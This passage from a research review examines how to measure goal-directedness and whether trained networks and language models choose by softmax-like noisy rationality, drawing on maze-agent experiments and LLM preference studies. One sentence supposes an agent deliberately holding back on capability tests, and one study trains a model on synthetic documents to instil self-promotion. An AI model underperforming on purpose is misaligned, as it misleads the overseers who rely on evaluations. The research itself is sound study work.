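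Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If these always coincide in the maze, all three get the same score. A second mouse competing for the cheese adds another problem, because the best action for each mouse depends on the other's policy. Solving for both together takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. MEG can treat the second mouse's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, but this ignores how each mouse would respond to the other.

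Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system is goal-directed depends on the observer's choice of frame. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. The score is still not arbitrary, because once an observer has fixed the environment, the variables and the noise model, it is a factual question whether a utility function predicts the system's behaviour better than chance.

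Looking inside the network might make the measurement depend less on the choice of variables, and MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be recognised inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large networks, and it concerns weights rather than hidden states, which change with the input.

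*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) changes the definition to make it easier to compute. It measures how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly drawn reward than from drawing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate these odds. In small decision processes with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimised policies did less often. The classifier doesn't need to identify a particular goal, but its estimate depends on how the researchers draw the rewards.

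*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) objects that MEG confuses willingness with ability. Its own measure divides the agent's gain over random choice by the gain the agent could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell, which points to the right side 80% of the time, and always follows it. Another always knows where the cheese is but goes there only 80% of the time. MEG for the cheese is 0.19 for both mice. The newer measure is 1 for the first mouse, because it does the best it can, and 0.6 for the second. Unlike MEG, the newer measure is negative for an agent that does worse than random.

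This method requires measuring the agent's capabilities separately, for example by testing it on each part of the task. If the agent also holds back on those tests, they underestimate its capabilities and it appears more goal-directed than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a simpler score, the distance between an agent's action probabilities and those of an optimal policy. This avoids fitting a β, but an agent that tries hard without the necessary skill will again look less goal-directed than it is.

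## Tests of noisy-rational models on trained networks

Most methods for inferring or measuring a network's goals assume that its choices follow softmax, but researchers have only recently begun to test this on trained networks. The fits of β in games were one such test. Other studies have used simpler choices, such as which of two objects to walk to, and compared many options with one another.

### What would count as a test

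Softmax becomes testable when the same options appear in many pairs. 24 options form 276 pairs but have only 23 independent score differences, so scores fitted to some pairs can be used to predict choices in the rest.

Suppose a network picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has a single ordering of the options and picks the higher one more often, it must pick A over C more than 50% of the time. If the probability is also the same increasing function of the difference in scores for every pair, the network must pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because A's score exceeds C's by more than it exceeds B's. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity, and every random utility model with independent, identically distributed noise satisfies it.

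Softmax makes an exact prediction, because its log odds add up. The log odds are 0.847 for each of the first two pairs, so they must be 1.694 for A over C, which is 84.5%. Gaussian noise of equal size for every option gives almost the same figure, 85.3%. Here is how four possible results would bear on the three hypotheses:

| A over C | Single ordering | Strong stochastic transitivity | Softmax |
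|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 60% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 75% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 84.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An observer can also check whether the scores stay the same when the wording, the surroundings or the network's training changes. If the scores are supposed to be utilities, they should match values from another source, such as the average value of a lottery's prizes.

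### Maze agents choosing between objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to find an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, and another 96 learned to reach two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a training goal, for 100 episodes per pair.

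For each agent, the researchers scored every object by the Elo method, which is used to rank chess players. Elo scores are softmax scores in different units, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for an average of 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. This average excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, because it includes others that trained in mazes with a worthless second object. Training did not require consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so the agents could easily have failed this test.

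Predicting the direction of a preference tests the ordering of the scores but not softmax, since any increasing function of the same scores would predict the same directions. The predicted probabilities are more informative, and in held-out pairs they differed from the observed ones by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Sampling error in 100 episodes would explain at most about 4 of those points, though it could explain more if many episodes ended before the agent reached either object.

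Brown and Young also fitted the scores to all the data at once, counting "reached neither object" as a third outcome. The average KL divergence between the observed and fitted probabilities was 0.092, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. Softmax therefore captures most of the pattern in these choices, but if it were exactly right, sampling error would leave a divergence of only about 0.01. All the fitted models use softmax, so we can't tell whether another curve would fit better or whether the problem is having only one score per object.

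Some of the apparent noise may arise because the percentages are averaged over mazes in which the agent and the objects start in random places. An agent that always went to the nearer object would reach each one first about half the time, so it would look indifferent without ever choosing randomly.

The scores also depend on earlier training. Agents were still somewhat attracted to the first object's features after training on the second. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. Its predictions were worse when it ignored everything before the last stage of training, with their divergence from the observed choices rising from 0.151 to 0.204.

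### Stated preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times at a sampling temperature of 1. They then fitted a Gaussian random utility model in which each outcome x has its own mean utility μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x):

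P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The fit predicted held-out preferences more accurately for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer with scale, with a probability below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed coherent value systems. Both results are about how models order outcomes, since the accuracy figure counts only whether the fit picks the preferred outcome.

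Another test checked whether the fitted utilities behave like expected utilities. If they do, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should be halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. The average error shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of victories by particular Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. The error in this second version had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

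This test checks more than the ordering of options, but for many lotteries its result depends on the noise model. If the noise is the same for every option, an even lottery between A and B has a utility halfway between theirs exactly when A is chosen over the lottery as often as the lottery is chosen over B, whatever curve links utility differences to choice probabilities. For a 90–10 lottery, or when the variances differ, the fitted distances depend on the Gaussian assumption. Passing the test would not show that a model maximises expected utility, because an agent that makes softmax errors about exact expected utilities would also pass, although it violates the linearity condition of random expected utility.

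Models also often respond to the position of an option. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use a fixed letter to express indifference. That is plausible, but it means that part of the fitted noise comes from behaviour that is not random, since someone who knew the order of the options could predict these answers.

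The fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also remained strongly correlated across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels. The correlation across sampling temperatures was above 0.99. But correlation ignores scale, so this result would be the same whether or not changing the temperature changed β.

Stated preferences also partly carried over to open-ended answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

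### Inconsistencies that one ordering cannot explain

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) object to treating a language model's inconsistencies as noise around a single ordering, and cite Mazeika and colleagues' fit as an example. They gave four tasks of 50 items each to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

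The test of strong stochastic transitivity had three steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. For every three items, measure how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one falls short of the larger of the other two rates, counting zero if it does not fall short. Average the results.
3. Fit an increasing curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between two items' averages, simulate 1,000 data sets from it, and compare their shortfalls with the real one.

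The third step is needed because sampling error produces some shortfall even if the condition holds. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

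Pooling answers to different prompts could create such a cycle, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt and order. The excess shortfall remained statistically significant throughout, but its size varied greatly, with a median of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The simulations also rely on an approximation, because average win rates exactly reflect the underlying scores only under certain conditions.

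A second statistic tests whether log odds add, as softmax requires. If they do, then for any three options the product of the win rates around the triple is the same in both directions. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, the products are 0.123 and 0.068, so softmax fails. In these models too, the products differed by more than expected from the simulations. Because the simulations allowed any increasing curve, this is evidence against the whole class of models with one score per item, including softmax.

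### What the violations rule out

Chawla and colleagues write that every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but this holds only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. In Mazeika and colleagues' model, each outcome has its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 10. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time, but A beats C only 58% of the time, whereas strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92%.

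Outright cycles are harder to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' model. The model has independent Gaussian noise, so the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, and true win rates cannot form a cycle.

An agent that draws its utility function at random can also produce cycles, so cycles alone do not rule out random utility in this wider sense. But no single ordering can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so those three win rates cannot add up to more than 2, whatever probability the agent gives each ordering. A cycle with three win rates of 80% would add up to 2.4 and rule out every random utility model. The average shortfall does not test whether this limit is broken.

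Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of up to five orderings as an explanation. For each question, the model draws an ordering, then either follows a softmax rule based on that ordering's scores or, with some probability, answers at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives and little or no gain on jokes and populations.

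A model can have more than one ordering without having more than one set of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ordering with the most weight. The model seems to have been confused about Denver, and the fitted orderings describe this confusion rather than competing goals.

Mixtures also leave some violations unexplained. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ordering, yet the median excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the mixture also put all its weight on one ordering, and the excess was 3.3 points. A single softmax ordering satisfies strong stochastic transitivity even with random answers mixed in, so something else must be causing these violations. The noise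 may be correlated across items, though Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such correlation from a mixture.

### Predicting moves from inferred values

Moving through a grid towards a goal requires planning, unlike choosing between described outcomes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to GPT-OSS 20B in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The network had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, and could see the whole grid at every step. The data contained 3,194 decisions.

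Researchers assumed that a trained network picks each move by softmax with β = 1 over the values of the states that the available moves lead to. They modelled a state's value as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations for that state, and chose the weights that made the network's observed moves most probable. In states left out of the fitting, the model predicted 45.2% of the moves the network made after reasoning, and 29.2% of those it made when forced to move without reasoning. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would be right 25% of the time.

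The two figures are not directly comparable. Okcu and colleagues point out that, without reasoning, the network strongly favoured some moves. Always guessing the most common move might then be right much more than 25% of the time, so 29.2% could be worse than this guess.

Low accuracy does not by itself refute softmax either. If an agent takes three actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, even someone who knows these probabilities exactly can predict only 70% of its actions. The values may also depend on the activations in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. A control experiment in a different grid gives some evidence about this. When the method was trained on the network's own moves, it predicted only 45.4% of those moves in new states. When it was trained on optimal moves, it predicted 96.0% of them. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves by how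 good they are for the task.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues also asked whether the network acts on the information it has. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to estimate where the agent is and whether it has the key. These estimates give a probability for every possible state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best single move under those probabilities, minus the expected value of the move the network made.

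Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in one square and a 40% chance that it is in another. Going left is worth 2 in the first square and 0 in the second, while going right is worth 0 and 1. Left then has an expected value of 1.2 and right 0.4, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.8. If the agent knew its square, it could expect 1.6, which is 0.4 more than going left. This difference is the value of perfect information, which Okcu and colleagues measure separately so that they do not count uncertainty about the state as a failure to act on beliefs.

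The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. A softmax agent sometimes takes inferior actions, so a gap above zero does not by itself mean that something is wrong. With values of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, an agent that knows its state perfectly has an average gap of 0.36. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

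The probes identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, so reasoning did not narrow the gap by making their estimates sharper. These estimates may also differ from the information the network uses. In three cases, the network walked into a wall even though it correctly answered in a separate question that the way was blocked. A noisy-rational model would treat these moves as random errors, but they could also come from a consistent failure to use that information.

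### Errors that depend on difficulty

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested the same network in grids that ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and from no inner walls to a full maze. The network made more errors in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

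We would expect an agent pursuing the goal to be stable under rotation and reflection, as the network is, but the effect of grid size is hard to explain using softmax with a fixed β. A wrong move in these grids adds at most two steps to the path, however large the grid is, so a network choosing by softmax over path lengths should not err more often just because the grid is larger. Extra walls could make it err more often, because they reduce the number of equally good moves. To explain the effect of size, β would have to fall as grids grow, as in Lerner's model of rationality that varies with the state. Finding the best move is harder in a large grid, so the errors probably reflect difficulty in planning.

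Some errors were also biased towards the key. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the network still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key, compared with perhaps half expected by chance. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the network collected the key 67.3% of the time. An observer could explain this by assigning the key a small reward, or by assigning reward only to the goal and attributing the bias to a mistaken belief that keys are needed. The choice frequencies do not distinguish between these explanations, which is the ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

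### Randomness that enters before the last token

The researchers measured this network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly and counting how often it took each action. They could not use its final softmax layer, because after reasoning the probability of the chosen action was close to 1. An observer who read only the final probabilities would conclude that the agent was almost deterministic, with a very high β, even though it often acted differently on another run.

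Okcu and colleagues traced how a decision forms by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing an answer. The average probability of the action the network eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through. They also combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The network then gave a probability of 60–67% to the action that matched the reasoning and 13–17% to the one that matched the prompt.

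Much of the randomness therefore comes from the words that the network samples while reasoning. Sampling temperature is difficult to relate to β because it affects hundreds or thousands of tokens before the action. A mixture of orderings could also arise this way, since different reasoning may lead a model to weigh the options differently. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chawla and colleagues found several orderings on some tasks in Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered without a separate reasoning stage.

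### Stability under further training

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used Mazeika and colleagues' Gaussian fit to study how further training changes a model's preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents meant to give it a particular behaviour, such as promoting itself. They then measured decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Decisiveness fell from 0.653 to 0.334, as if the model's typical choice had gone from an 83–17 split to a 67–33 split. In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.848 to 0.416.

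Decisiveness fell less, to 0.445 and 0.733, when they trained the version of the model from before instruction training and added the resulting changes to the finished model. A lower score could mean smaller differences in utility between outcomes or less precise choices (a lower β), because choices reveal only the product of β and utility. It could also mean that an option's position influences the model's answers more. Utilities fitted to one version of a network may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even when nobody intended to change its preferences.

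### Where the results conflict

The accuracies of almost 90% for maze agents and 45% for GPT-OSS 20B measure different kinds of prediction, so they do not show that the maze agents are much closer to softmax. Brown and Young predicted which of two objects a maze agent would reach more often over 100 episodes, while Okcu and colleagues predicted GPT-OSS 20B's individual moves among four options. If an agent picks the better of two options 70% of the time, an observer can predict its more frequent choice every time but its individual choices only 70% of the time.

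A single ordering can also predict a network's preferences well when they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a network picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. The ordering A, B, C predicts the preferred option in all three pairs, so there is no cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 90%. This could explain much of the apparent conflict between Mazeika and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues. The two studies also used different items. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact, while Chawla and colleagues compared items of the same kind, where close scores make reversals more likely.

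Chawla and colleagues' results partly support the claim that coherence improves with capability. Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess shortfall than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. The Qwen results were mixed. The newer Qwen 3.6 35B did better than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and populations, but its excess shortfall on the moral dilemmas was larger, at 8.6 percentage points compared with 3.9 for Qwen 2.5 14B.

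The two studies disagree about how to interpret the remaining inconsistencies. Mazeika and colleagues treat them as noise in a single value system, whereas Chawla and colleagues attribute many of them to several preference orderings. On some tasks a mixture of orderings gives better predictions, which favours the second view but does not show that the orderings exist separately inside the network. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for them in the network's reasoning or activations, but reading an ordering from the activations would not show that the network uses it. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided GPT-OSS 20B was from its activations, but when they replaced the activations of 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision, the model switched to that decision's action at most 20.8% of the time.
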